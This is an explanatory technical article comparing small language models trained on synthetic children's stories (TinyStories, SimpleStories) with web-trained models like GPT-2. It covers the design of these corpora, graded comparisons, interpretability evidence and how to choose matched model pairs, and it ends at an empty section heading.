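# Comparing language models trained on simple synthetic stories with models trained on web text

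## What story-trained models are and how they were first compared with GPT-2

A story-trained model is a small language model trained only on simple stories written by a larger language model. Such models train in hours and are small enough for researchers to study part by part. Researchers compare them with web-trained models, which learn from broad text collected mostly from the internet, to find out what the narrow training text contributes and which findings about a model's internal workings hold more widely. Eldan and Li, two Microsoft researchers, made the first well-known comparison of this kind in *TinyStories* (2023). They reported that models with a few million parameters could continue a children's story better than the much larger GPT-2 models, a web-trained family that OpenAI released in 2019.

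### How a language model works

A language model takes text and computes the probability of each possible next token. A token can be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. A tokenizer, a procedure fixed before training, splits the text into tokens. One tokenizer might keep "decorations" whole while another splits it into "decor" and "ations". To write a story, a program picks a token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A setting called temperature controls how often the program picks less likely tokens. At temperature zero, it always picks the most likely one.

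The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are adjustable numbers. A new network has random parameters and produces gibberish, as Quanta Magazine's *Tiny Language Models Come of Age* explains. Training runs the network over a large body of text, the training corpus, and adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that came next. The usual measure of error is the loss, the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the right token. The lowest loss Eldan and Li report for a story-trained model is 1.18, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 31% for the right token.

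Both kinds of model are transformers, a network design that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe as a series of additions. The network first looks up a list of numbers, the embedding, for each token. The embedding then passes through a stack of layers, each with two parts. The attention part contains several heads, which move information from earlier tokens to the current one. The other part, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), processes each token separately through units called neurons. Each part adds its output to the token's running list of numbers, and that running list is the residual stream. If *e* is the embedding and *a* and *m* are the outputs of the attention and MLP parts, the residual stream after *n* layers is

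*x*ₙ = *e* + *a*₁ + *m*₁ + … + *a*ₙ + *m*ₙ

A final step turns the last value of the stream into one probability per token in the vocabulary.

An activation is the list of numbers that the model computes at one layer for one token, for example *x*₃ for the word "dog" in a particular sentence. The length of the residual stream is the model's width, or hidden size. Elhage and colleagues point out that the individual positions in the stream have no special meaning, because one could rotate the whole stream, and rotate every matrix that connects to it in the same way, without changing the model's behaviour. Two models can therefore behave the same way with completely different activations, so comparing those activations entry by entry makes no sense.

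### How Eldan and Li made TinyStories

GPT-2 small and GPT-Neo small, an open model of similar design, are web-trained models with about 125 million parameters each, and both rarely stay coherent for more than a few words. Eldan and Li asked whether English is too hard for a network that size, or whether the obstacle is the breadth of the training text, since a model trained on Wikipedia has to learn facts from every field along with the grammar. To find out, they wanted a corpus that kept grammar, everyday facts and simple reasoning but dropped most of the breadth.

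Eldan and Li had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write the TinyStories corpus. When they simply requested stories suited to 4-year-olds, the results were very repetitive. Eldan told Quanta Magazine that about a fifth of the stories would be about children in the park who were scared of the slides. So he and Li compiled a list of about 1,500 basic words. For each story, a program drew one verb, one noun and one adjective at random and generated a prompt for a story that used all three. It also added random requirements such as dialogue, a plot twist or a bad ending. Given "decorate", "thunder", "ancient" and a bad ending, GPT-3.5 wrote a story in which a storm brings the roof down on a girl's decorations. The finished corpus has about two million stories. Eldan and Li also made a variant, TinyStories-Instruct, that places instructions such as a plot summary or a list of required words before each story.

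The prompt restricted the stories to the vocabulary of a 3- to 4-year-old, but this did not guarantee that they would stay within it. *On the Automatic Generation and Simplification of Children's Stories* (2023) tested language models on a similar request and found that the average word difficulty was about right, but none of the 750 stories kept every word within the range for age six or younger. The typical sentence in such a corpus is therefore simple, but the rarest words are not. Synthetic stories of this kind differ from child-directed human text, such as transcripts of parents talking to toddlers, and from formal toy languages, whose strings follow a few explicit rules and have no meaning.

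Most of the models that Eldan and Li trained on the stories had 1 to 35 million parameters and 1 to 8 layers, though their graded comparison includes some with 12 layers, and the largest model in it has roughly 80 million parameters. Eldan and Li used the GPT-Neo design, and each of the smaller models took at most 30 hours to train on a single graphics processor.

### The graded comparison

Standard benchmarks mostly require a single word or a short phrase, so they are a poor measure of whether a model can write. Eldan and Li wrote about 50 story openings by hand, many of which broke off mid-sentence at a grammatically awkward point. Each model completed each opening ten times at temperature 1. Eldan and Li then gave GPT-4 the opening and the completion, and told it that a student had written the completion. GPT-4 wrote a short assessment, then gave marks out of ten for grammar, creativity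 and consistency with the opening. Eldan and Li averaged the marks. GPT-2 and GPT-Neo tended to get stuck repeating themselves, so Eldan and Li cut those models' completions off where the repetition began, which probably raised their scores.

| Model | Creativity | Grammar | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story-trained, width 64, 4 layers | 3.97 | 5.31 | 3.77 |
| Story-trained, width 64, 8 layers | 4.68 | 6.14 | 4.45 |
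| Story-trained, width 128, 8 layers | 5.97 | 7.23 | 7.10 |
| Story-trained, width 256, 8 layers | 6.54 | 7.72 | 8.02 |
| Story-trained, width 768, 1 layer | 6.00 | 7.35 | 7.25 |
| Story-trained, width 768, 8 layers | 7.02 | 8.62 | 9.34 |
| GPT-Neo (125M) | 3.34 | 5.27 | 4.22 |
| GPT-2 small (125M) | 3.70 | 5.40 | 4.32 |
| GPT-2 medium (355M) | 4.22 | 6.27 | 5.34 |
| GPT-2 large (774M) | 4.30 | 6.43 | 6.04 |
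| GPT-4 | 8.21 | 8.75 | 9.93 |

Story-trained models matched GPT-2 small with very few parameters. A story-trained model with a width of 64 and four layers scored slightly below GPT-2 small on grammar and clearly below it on consistency. With eight layers and about one million parameters, it scored higher on grammar and the same or slightly higher on consistency. A story-trained model with a width of 256 beat GPT-2 large by almost two points on consistency.

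*Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories* (Finke, Sreedhara and colleagues, 2025) notes that the parameter counts in the TinyStories models' names exclude embeddings, and that TinyStories-33M has 68 million parameters in all. The model is still only a little over half the size of GPT-2 small, but comparing 33 million parameters with 125 million overstates the gap.

The larger problem with the test is that every opening was a children's story, the only kind of text the story-trained models had seen and a tiny part of what GPT-2 had seen. Timothy Nguyen, a researcher at DeepMind, told Quanta Magazine that a toddler who trained only on toddler tasks might also outdo an adult at them. The graded table did not include GPT-2 XL, the 1.5-billion-parameter version, but Eldan and Li printed its completions beside those of their own models. Given a story about a man who wants to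 take a girl's cat, GPT-2 XL produced a loop of threats that ended at the crematorium, while a story-trained model with 28 million parameters wrote a short, sad and coherent ending. But GPT-2 XL did better on a prompt that required factual knowledge, which the test left out. When a child in the prompt asked what language people speak in France, it answered French, while the 28-million-parameter model answered English.

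Another reason for caution is that GPT-4 wrote part of the training corpus and then graded the models trained on it. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured the bias this can cause. They had large models write answers to 30,000 prompts, fine-tuned copies of a smaller model on each set of answers, and had the large models judge the copies against each other. With GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 as teachers and judges, a copy of Mistral-7B had a win rate under its own teacher that averaged 23.6% above its mean across the two judges. With GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, the effect disappeared. It was strongest for the smallest students, although even those had at least a billion parameters, and all the students had ordinary pretraining before they saw any synthetic answers. Nobody has measured the bias for TinyStories. It is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because a human reader can see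 that the GPT-2 XL completions are incoherent, but it could easily be larger than a margin like 4.45 against 4.32.

Eldan and Li also checked whether their models were copying the training stories. They cut off 100 of these stories about 40% of the way through, had the models write new endings, and compared the new endings with the originals and with the whole corpus. Most endings shared little wording with the original, and most of their four- and five-word sequences appeared nowhere in the training text. Eldan and Li could not rule out a subtler kind of copying, in which a model reuses the plot of a training story and changes the details. A story produced this way could still get a high consistency score.

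The comparison shows that a network far smaller than GPT-2 small can write several coherent paragraphs of English if the subject matter is narrow enough, so small size alone cannot explain GPT-2's incoherence. It does not show that story-trained models are better at English in general. It also does not isolate the effect of the training text, because GPT-2 differs from the story-trained models in size and training method too.

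Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2025) later ran a more controlled comparison in *Readability ≠ Learnability*. They trained transformers of 262,000 to 33 million parameters on one corpus each, for the same number of tokens. The corpora included TinyStories, a sample of web text called FineWeb, and machine-written stories for college-educated readers with words such as "verisimilitude". The small web-trained models struggled to stay coherent, which supports Eldan and Li's suspicion about breadth. But the models trained on the adult stories did about as well as those trained on children's stories, so childlike wording cannot explain the difference. The variety of word sequences in the corpus was a better predictor. Machine-written stories from a template contain fewer distinct sequences than web text does. Each model was also coherent only on text like its own training corpus, which is a good reason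 to distrust any comparison that tests models only on text like one model's training data.

Comparisons among the story-trained models avoid most of these difficulties. Eldan and Li tentatively concluded from them that width matters more for facts and depth matters more for keeping track of the story. A model with 21 million parameters and a single layer got some factual prompts right but failed every prompt that required it to track who was who or what was where. A model of width 64 with more layers showed the opposite pattern. This is weak evidence because their tables contain only nine factual prompts and six tracking prompts.

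### Readable heads and neurons

Eldan and Li also argued that their models are more interpretable than larger ones, meaning that a person can say what individual parts do. This claim has mattered most for later research, although their evidence for it is preliminary, as they acknowledged.

To study attention, the researchers used a one-layer model with 16 heads, because each head in a single-layer model directly affects the output. They plotted which earlier tokens each head attended to as the model processed a paragraph about two children looking for a banana. Several heads always attended to tokens at a fixed distance, while the attention of others depended on content. One of these connected "the" and "a" to "banana", another connected them to "park", and a third connected most words to the children's names. This division is plausible, since nearby words are usually enough to predict "the"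 but not which fruit the story is about. However, the evidence for it comes from only one model and one paragraph.

To examine individual neurons, the TinyStories paper ran 20 stories, about 8,000 tokens, through a one-million-parameter model and listed the tokens on which a given neuron was most active. It arbitrarily chose the first two neurons of the next-to-last layer. One was active on pronouns that were the subject of a sentence, the other on action verbs. A neuron from the layer before responded to adjectives. The neuron with the largest activations in the model responded to the point where a story introduces its main character. The paper then applied the same method to two neurons from around layer 12 of GPT-2 XL and found no apparent pattern.

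Four neurons against two is a very small sample, and one of the four was chosen because it stood out. The setup also favored the story-trained model. GPT-2 XL is more than a thousand times larger, and the text was again children's stories, so a GPT-2 neuron that responds to legal phrases or computer code would have looked meaningless. Most importantly, Eldan and Li did not examine a web-trained model with one million parameters, so there is no way to tell whether the story-trained neurons were readable because of the stories or because the network was tiny. They also did not try to match the activations of the two models, so their evidence about how training text affects a model's internals is indirect.

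These models may also be readable because they have little to compute. *Self-Ablating Transformers* (2025), an interpretability study that uses TinyStories, says that intricate mechanisms are unlikely to form in models trained on such simple text, but that simpler ones should, such as the mechanism that works out which of two people in a sentence receives something.

The main successor to the corpus is SimpleStories. Finke and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to write about two million stories in English and as many in Japanese. They varied the topic, theme, style and narrative features in the prompts to make the stories less formulaic. They also released models with 1.25 to 35 million parameters, trained on SimpleStories with a tokenizer built for it.

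## Deciding what the comparison is meant to show

A researcher might compare a story-trained model with a web-trained one to try out an interpretability method on a simpler model, to find out whether a mechanism from one model also exists in the other, to measure what broad training data adds, or to test whether models with different training data arrive at similar representations. A pair of models that suits one of these purposes can be useless for another.

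### Four purposes

Interpretability methods are hard to test because nobody knows the right answer in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a language model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Each feature is a direction in the activations that responds to one recognisable property of the text. If the autoencoder produces a feature for loud noises, for example, there is usually no way to tell whether the language model uses that direction in its computation.

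In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) built a story-trained model whose neurons are easier to interpret. It has five layers, a width of 256, and 8,192 neurons in each MLP. Only the eight most active neurons in an MLP contribute to its output for any token, which pushes each neuron to specialise. To check this, they had GPT-4o-mini describe a neuron from the passages that activated it most, then use the description to guess which of 20 new passages would activate it. The guesses were right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for an ordinary story-trained model with the same loss and 50% for chance.

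The researchers then used the known neurons as an answer key to compare a sparse autoencoder with a transcoder, a similar network that predicts the MLP's output from the MLP's input. For each true neuron, they found the closest match in each dictionary by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. The average was 0.71 for the transcoder and 0.47 for the sparse autoencoder, so the transcoder recovered the true neurons better in this one story-trained model. Researchers can then check whether it also does better on the web-trained model.

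In *Prototype Language Models*, Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) went through both stages with a new architecture that builds most of each prediction from a few learned prototypes, each tied to a cluster of similar training passages. They used TinyStories to analyze individual predictions and compare settings. They then trained versions with 130 million to 1.6 billion parameters on up to 50 billion tokens, which matched ordinary models on standard benchmarks or stayed within 2.5 percentage points of them. The small and large models do not have to resemble each other for this purpose. If anything, a method is more convincing when it works despite large differences between them.

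Looking for a shared mechanism is more demanding. A mechanism is a set of components that together do one job, such as working out which character "she" refers to. To show that two models share a mechanism, a researcher must find components that do the job in both and show that removing them spoils the same predictions. A negative result is harder to interpret, because predicting the stories may not require the mechanism, the network may be too small for it, or the search may have missed it.

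To measure what broad data adds, a researcher needs to compare two models with the same architecture, size, tokenizer and amount of training. The difference between them must be larger than the difference within a seed pair, which is two models that differ only in their random starting parameters or the order of their training data. A comparison of GPT-2 with the original TinyStories models does not meet this standard.

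The idea that models converge comes from Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They argue that different neural networks represent data in increasingly similar ways. For instance, as vision models and language models get larger, they become more alike in which items they represent as close together and which as far apart. They suggest that the networks are heading towards a shared statistical model of reality, which they liken to Plato's ideal forms.

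Testing the hypothesis on story-trained and web-trained models, whose training data differ greatly, takes a series of models of increasing ability on each corpus, because the hypothesis concerns a trend. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) restates it as the claim that representations become more similar as networks scale, so low similarity between one tiny model and GPT-2 would not refute it. Evidence for it would be similarity that rises along the series and stays above a baseline calibrated for chance. The choice of test text also affects the result because, as *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out, a representation is a product of both the model and the data one feeds it. Two models could represent a story about a dog in similar ways but differ greatly on a contract.

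The two corpora are also not independent. The models that wrote TinyStories had learned from web text, so the stories share some of its word associations. Agreement between a model trained on TinyStories and one trained on web text could come from these shared associations.

Philosophical critics also dispute what the convergence would mean. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align but objects that the underlying reality in Huh and colleagues' account is not a representation, so representations cannot converge on it. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) offers a more modest reading, in which models converge on a statistical model of whatever structure generates their observations, and warns that some of the reported agreement may be spurious correlation. The modest reading is easier to apply to this comparison. Children's stories and web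 pages share grammar and everyday facts but little else, so we would expect partial convergence at most.

### Whether story-trained models are representative

The comparison is much less interesting if story-trained models have little in common with the models people use. The argument for story-trained models is that they are the simplest models that still write real English. Korznikov and his co-authors contrast them with toy models that do modular arithmetic or track a board game, whose lessons may not transfer because they process no natural language. Finke, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) add in *Introducing SimpleStories* that web text is so unstructured that it gives researchers little idea of what to look for inside a model. A network with two or three layers might also be small enough to describe completely, as a program with many lookup tables. If current methods cannot fully describe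 a network that small, they are unlikely to fully describe a large one.

The objection is that such a description might not be worth much. TinyStories is so simple that short-range word statistics and some memorisation may account for most of a model's performance. A wide one-layer model writes passable sentences, although its stories wander, and it could do so mainly by knowing which words tend to follow the previous two or three. If so, anyone who analysed it would find a collection of heuristics and nothing resembling a step of reasoning, and it is hard to see what that would reveal about GPT-4.

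Timothy Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, provides some numbers on this. He is the DeepMind researcher who compared story-trained models to toddlers. He trained a 160-million-parameter transformer on TinyStories and tried to reproduce its predictions with rules based on counts in the training text. After "the tired dog", one rule uses all three words, another drops "tired", and a third accepts any word in its place. Under the third rule, the probability of "slept" is

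count("the … dog slept") / count("the … dog" followed by any word)

A rule can look back at most seven tokens, and the largest set contains 378 rules. For each prediction, Nguyen picked the rule whose probabilities came closest to the transformer's. That rule and the transformer had the same top choice 79% of the time on TinyStories and 68% of the time on Wikipedia.

The 79% supports the objection less strongly than it seems to, because Nguyen calls his result descriptive rather than explanatory. He selects each rule after seeing the model's answer, and his method doesn't predict which rule will fit next time. He also has hundreds of rules to choose from, so some will match by luck. The 68% for Wikipedia is just as important, because if short-range statistics make a story-trained model uninteresting, much the same complaint applies to a model trained on an encyclopedia. The 11-point gap also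 doesn't cleanly measure what broader text adds, because Nguyen trained on TinyStories four times over and on Wikipedia only once.

Some direct evidence also suggests that story-trained models do more than count nearby words. Korznikov and his co-authors gave their model the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", and it gave "eat" a probability of 98%. With all but 11 neurons switched off, the probability was almost the same. One of these neurons responded to hunger. When the researchers forced its activation to a large negative value, the probability of "eat" fell sharply and unrelated verbs such as "spin" became more likely. "Hungry" is the eighth word back from the blank, just out of reach of Nguyen's rules if each word is one token. The same method worked on 14 of 15 other prompts, with a median of 12 neurons. These are still heuristics, but they involve a character's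 state as well as nearby words.

The neurons described in the same paper specialise in surface syntax, the states of characters and simple narrative conventions. The researchers say that a model of this size cannot represent features for abstract reasoning, world knowledge or long-range dependencies. The choice of story corpus may matter too. Finke and colleagues list formulaic plots, corrupted stories and misspelled words among the faults of TinyStories, and they later reported that models trained on SimpleStories were more interpretable than those trained on TinyStories. A finding from one story corpus therefore needs checking on the other before anyone extends it to web text.

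The objection seems right about reasoning and factual knowledge, so a story-trained model is a poor starting point for studying either. It is much weaker against using such a model to try out methods, or to study mechanisms for grammar and for keeping track of characters. A researcher who wants to measure what broad data adds can treat the objection as a hypothesis to test, since it implies that the web-trained model will contain mechanisms that a story-trained model of equal size lacks.

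### What it means for a mechanism to carry over

A researcher who finds a component in a story-trained model may want to claim that web-trained models have it too. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, argues that such claims are often vague about what the two models are supposed to share. He distinguishes five ways in which components can correspond. An attention head that attends to the previous token illustrates all five. At "dog" in "the old dog", for example, this head attends to "old".

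The correspondence is functional if both models have a head that does this job. It is developmental if the head appears at a similar point in training, and positional if it sits in the same layer or at a similar relative depth. It is relational if the head connects to the same kinds of other parts. For example, heads that look back one token often supply information to an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that came after it. The correspondence is configurational if the heads occupy the same region of the space of possible weights or have the same geometry. Trott considers only functional correspondence strictly necessary for saying that two components do the same thing.

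He then tested two of the five on Pythia, a family of web-trained models whose developers released several seeds and many intermediate checkpoints. He used nine seeds at each of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and ran ten English stories through 16 checkpoints of each. For a sentence of *n* tokens, a head's score was

*R* = (1 / (*n* − 1)) · Σ *A*(*i*, *i* − 1), summed from *i* = 2 to *n*

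where *A*(*i*, *i* − 1) is the share of attention that the head gives to token *i* − 1 when the model processes token *i*. A score of 1 would mean that the head attends to the previous token and nothing else.

The timing was very regular. Strong one-token-back heads emerged after about 1,000 training steps, or two billion tokens, at every size. The curves of each model's highest score over training had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of the same size and 0.95 between different sizes. In larger models, the heads emerged slightly earlier and reached a higher peak score. Their location was much less regular. In the smallest model, the head appeared in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others, and different sizes agreed even less. Trott did not test whether the heads contribute to the models' predictions.

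All these models were trained on the same data, so comparing them shows how much agreement to expect when only size and seed vary. If the head appears in different layers in two seeds of one model, a difference in layer between a story-trained and a web-trained model is very weak evidence that the training data affects where the head forms.

The other axes need care with such a pair. Eldan and Li saw heads in their one-layer model that always attended a fixed distance back, so a functional match for this head is plausible, although nobody showed what those heads contributed. The usual relational match is impossible because a one-layer model has no later layer in which an induction head could use this head's output. Timing is also hard to compare. TinyStories has about 480 million tokens by Nguyen's count, so a model would have to go through it more than four times to reach two billion, and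 it is unclear whether a repeated token should count as much as a new one. A configurational claim requires even more preparation, because one model's space has to be fitted to the other's before comparing any geometry.

### Evidence that findings carry over

Two recent studies bear on whether findings survive a change of training text, though neither directly compares a story-trained model with a matched web-trained one. Im, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, worked out mathematically what a transformer's weights should look like early in training. They found that simple statistics of the corpus determine them. One of these statistics describes which word follows which:

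*B*ᵢⱼ = *P*(*i*) · (*P*(*j* | *i*) − 1/*V*)

Here *P*(*i*) is the frequency of word *i*, *P*(*j* | *i*) is how often word *j* comes directly after it, and *V* is the number of words in the vocabulary. The value is positive when *j* follows *i* more often than it would if every word were equally likely. A second statistic identifies words that are interchangeable because similar words precede them, such as "happy" and "sad". The third tracks which words appear anywhere earlier in the text, and so links "fish" to "pond". After *s* small training steps at learning rate *η*, the matrix that produces the model's predictions is within 3*s*²*η*² of *sηB*. The formulas for the other weight matrices combine two or more of these statistics.

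To test this, Im and her co-authors trained a three-layer model without MLPs on TinyStories, cut down to its 3,000 most frequent words. At a low learning rate, the cosine similarity between predicted and actual weights never fell below 0.998. At a rate ten times higher, the similarity was at least 0.9 after 30 passes through the data and above 0.7 after 100. By then the loss had dropped from 8.00 to 5.35, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.5% for the right word. The model had therefore learned very little compared with models that write coherent stories.

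The researchers then studied Pythia-1.4B. They couldn't read the word associations directly off its weights because it has MLPs and multiple heads per layer, so they fed it one token at a time and compared the relationships among the resulting activations with their formulas. They took the word statistics from 100,000 samples of OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. Early in training, the activations agreed strongly with the formulas at every layer, and the attention weights agreed strongly at every layer except the first. The agreement then weakened as training continued, starting with the earlier layers.

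The method of calculating early weights from a corpus carried over from TinyStories to Pythia, but the associations themselves need not, since each corpus has its own statistics. A web-trained model may connect "fish" with recipes more than with ponds. The match is also looser than it may appear, because Pythia trained on the Pile and the OpenWebText counts are only a stand-in for its real training data. The formulas best describe what a model has learned early in training, before it can do very much.

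The evidence on behaviour is broader. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, examined 1,418 checkpoints of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. The models were transformers and two other designs, Mamba and RWKV. They recorded the probability each checkpoint gave to tens of thousands of words in natural sentences, and tried to predict it from three quantities: how common the word is, how often it follows the preceding four words, and how close its meaning is to that of the context.

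All the models passed through the same phases. At first their predictions came to reflect how common each word is. The influence of word frequency then fell while that of five-word sequences rose, and finally both levelled off. At the peak of the first phase, the three quantities explained 86% to 98% of the variation in the models' predictions. After the earliest steps, they always explained at least half of it, even in the largest models. Small models stayed closer to plain word frequency throughout. Michaelov and his co-authors suggest that the task of predicting the next word may itself produce these phases.

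They claim consistency across training data in their title, but the two training corpora were OpenWebText and the Pile, and neither is a story corpus. The Mamba and RWKV models were also small and trained only briefly. Nguyen fills part of the gap because he also followed his TinyStories models through training. Simple rules described them best early on, and more complex rules described them best later. The order of learning therefore seems to be the same for stories and web text, although the two studies measured it differently.

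If both kinds of model first learn word frequencies and then short sequences of words, they will share features for common words and phrases whatever else they have learned. Some agreement between them is therefore likely and not very informative. A researcher who wants to show that a more interesting mechanism carries over should choose test cases that a model cannot solve from nearby words alone, such as the hungry Jack example.

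### Choosing the pair to fit the purpose

| Purpose | Models it needs | Result that would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Try out a method | A story-trained model with known internal units, then a web-trained model of any size | The method recovers the known units and still works on the web-trained model |
| Look for a shared mechanism | Several seeds of each kind, with enough layers for the mechanism to form | Components do the same job in both, and removing them causes the same errors |
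| Measure what broad data adds | Two models that differ only in training text, plus a seed pair for each corpus | A difference between the two that is larger than the difference within a seed pair |
| Test for convergence | A series of increasingly capable models on each corpus | Similarity that rises with capability and stays above the level expected by chance |

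## Choosing two models and recording how they differ

A researcher can compare two released models or train a new pair. Released models are free, and other people have often studied them already, but they differ in many ways besides their training text. Each of these differences is a confound, meaning it could explain a result that the researcher wants to attribute to the text. Training a matched pair, which is two models with the same design and training procedure but different training text, removes most of these confounds.

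Training a matched pair at this size takes little compute. Finke and colleagues report that a single A100 graphics processor can train any of their SimpleStories models in 12 hours, so three seeds on each of two corpora would take at most three days. The greater drawback is that nobody else has studied the new models, so the researcher can't build on earlier work about their heads and features. The web-trained model will probably also write incoherently, as small networks trained on web text tend to. A released pair is usually enough for trying out a method.

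### TinyStories-33M and GPT-2 small

An obvious released pair is TinyStories-33M, one of the larger models that Eldan and Li released, and GPT-2 small.

| | TinyStories-33M | GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 4 | 12 |
| Width | 768 | 768 |
| Total parameters | 68 million | 124 million |
| Tokenizer | GPT-2's, with 50,257 tokens | GPT-2's, with 50,257 tokens |
| Context length in training | 512 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
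| Attention | Two layers look back over the whole context, two over 256 tokens | Every layer looks back over the whole context |
| Tokens per training step | 655,360 | 524,288 |
| Corpus | TinyStories, about 2 million synthetic stories | WebText, about 8 million web documents |
| Passes through the corpus | About 20 | Undisclosed |
| Tokens seen | Roughly 10 billion (estimate) | Undisclosed |

The training settings for Eldan and Li's story-trained model come from its Hugging Face model card, *TinyStories 33M*. The attention pattern comes from the settings file of a compressed copy that someone else uploaded there. The main source for GPT-2 is OpenAI's original paper, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, by Radford, Wu and colleagues. That paper gives the parameter count as 117 million, but the Hugging Face model card, *GPT-2*, gives 124 million, which agrees with a count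 from the model's dimensions.

This pair is convenient mainly because both models use the same tokenizer. The model card for TinyStories-33M loads GPT-Neo's tokenizer, which Finke and colleagues identify as GPT-2's. Both models therefore split text in the same places, so a researcher can compare their activations token by token. Eldan and Li write that they kept only the 10,000 most common tokens, but the settings file lists all 50,257. Many of these never occur in children's stories, so TinyStories-33M was never trained on them. Its embedding for a legal term, for example, contains no useful information about the term's meaning. The SimpleStories models have their own tokenizer with 4,096 tokens, so anyone who pairs one of them with GPT-2 must first align the two tokenizations.

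Because the two models have equal widths, a researcher can rotate one model's activations onto the other's without adding or dropping dimensions, but individual positions in the activation vectors still have no shared meaning. GPT-2 has twelve layers and TinyStories-33M has four, so the sixth layer of GPT-2 doesn't necessarily do the same work as the second layer of TinyStories-33M. Finke and colleagues list 12 attention heads for TinyStories-33M, but the settings file lists 16, so anyone comparing heads should load the model and count them.

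The difference in attention matters less for short texts. Two of the four layers in TinyStories-33M can attend only to the last 256 tokens, but in a test passage no longer than that, they can attend to every earlier token, as GPT-2's layers can. Short passages also avoid unreliable activations at later positions. The settings file allows for 2,048 positions, but training covered only the first 512.

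The amount of training is harder to correct for. A reader who had seen the training curves in the TinyStories paper estimated that TinyStories-33M went through its corpus about 1.5 times, but was told on the model's Hugging Face page that it was about 20 times. By Nguyen's count of 480 million tokens in the corpus, that is about 9.6 billion tokens. OpenAI may well have trained GPT-2 on a similar number, since 40 gigabytes of English text comes to very roughly ten billion tokens, but it never disclosed how long it trained the model. Even if the totals were equal, TinyStories-33M trained on the same stories many times, while Radford and colleagues note that all four sizes of GPT-2 still underfit WebText and were still improving with more training.

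Eldan and Li say that their 28-million-parameter model has essentially the same architecture and training scheme as GPT-2 XL. That may be close enough for comparing the stories that two models write, but activations depend on depth, attention and training as well as on the text, so comparing them requires a closer match.

GPT-Neo small is a closer match for TinyStories-33M than GPT-2 small is, because it shares the GPT-Neo design as well as the tokenizer. However, it is still deeper than TinyStories-33M, and its training differs in more than the text. With either pair, a researcher can't measure how much the result depends on the random seed, because each model has only one released copy. Pythia has several seeds at small sizes, so a researcher could use it to measure seed effects for web-trained models, but not for story-trained ones.

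### How vocabulary distorts size

A model's parameter count includes its embeddings, which in a small model can outnumber everything else. With a vocabulary of *V* tokens and a width of *d*, the model needs

*V* × *d*

parameters to store one embedding per token. At a width of 64, a vocabulary of 50,257 needs 3,216,448 parameters, while a vocabulary of 10,000 needs 640,000. Some models need this many again for the final step that produces the probabilities. GPT-2 avoids the extra cost by using the same numbers for both purposes, which is the default setting in the Hugging Face software.

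For the GPT-2 and GPT-Neo designs, the layers themselves have about

12 × *n* × *d*²

parameters, where *n* is the number of layers. Of the 12, the attention part accounts for four and the MLP for eight. This leaves out some small terms, such as the numbers that encode a token's position.

| Model | Vocabulary | Token embeddings | Layers | Share in embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Width 64, 8 layers | 10,000 | 640,000 | 393,216 | 62% |
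| Width 64, 8 layers | 50,257 | 3,216,448 | 393,216 | 89% |
| TinyStories-33M | 50,257 | 38,597,376 | 28,311,552 | 58% |
| GPT-2 small | 50,257 | 38,597,376 | 84,934,656 | 31% |

The first two rows describe the same network with different vocabularies. The layers, which do nearly all the computing, are identical, yet one version has 1.0 million parameters and the other 3.6 million. GPT-2 small has less than twice as many parameters as TinyStories-33M in total, but three times as many in its layers. A comparison of activations depends mainly on the layers, so a researcher should report their parameters separately from those of the embeddings.

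The same arithmetic explains why SimpleStories has such a small vocabulary. Its smallest model has a width of 128 and 1.25 million parameters. At that width, embeddings for GPT-2's vocabulary would need 6.4 million parameters, more than five times as many as the whole model has.

### What is in the corpora

TinyStories is repetitive even though its prompts were random. Finke and colleagues counted four-word phrases in a tenth of the corpus and found that 59% of stories contain "once upon a time" and 28% contain "there was a little". They also found duplicated stories, text garbled by encoding errors, and violent scenes unsuitable for a children's story. Duplicates are a particular problem when a model trains for 20 passes, because it sees a story with two copies about 40 times. If one copy is in the training set and the other is in the test set, the model can also predict the test story from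 memory. Researchers should therefore remove such overlaps before measuring the loss.

These quirks show up in the weights. Finke and colleagues trained two single-layer models with about 8 million parameters each, one on TinyStories and one on SimpleStories. A simplified MLP let them calculate directly from the weights how strongly each token promotes each possible next token. They examined the 10,000 most extreme of the table's roughly ten million entries. In both models, many of these joined two pieces of a word, such as "decor" and "ations". In the TinyStories model, the strongest entry linked the start of a text to "once", and roughly 6% to 10% of the extreme entries involved garbled characters. A researcher comparing such a model with GPT-2 could easily mistake these patterns for an effect of simple language.

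Radford and colleagues built WebText by collecting every page linked in a Reddit post with at least three "karma", a score based on other users' votes. They removed duplicates and all Wikipedia pages, leaving 40 gigabytes of text. OpenAI never released it, so nobody outside the company can count its phrases as Finke and colleagues did for TinyStories. WebText contains no links from after December 2017, so it cannot overlap with TinyStories. The training data of a more recent web-trained model might include some of the same synthetic stories.

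WebText includes some children's literature. Radford and colleagues found *The Jungle Book* in it while checking for overlap with the Children's Book Test, in which a model picks the missing word in a passage from ten options. On passages without significant overlap, GPT-2 small picked the right common noun about 88% of the time. It writes children's stories badly, but it has evidently learned a lot about them.

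### How SimpleStories differs from TinyStories

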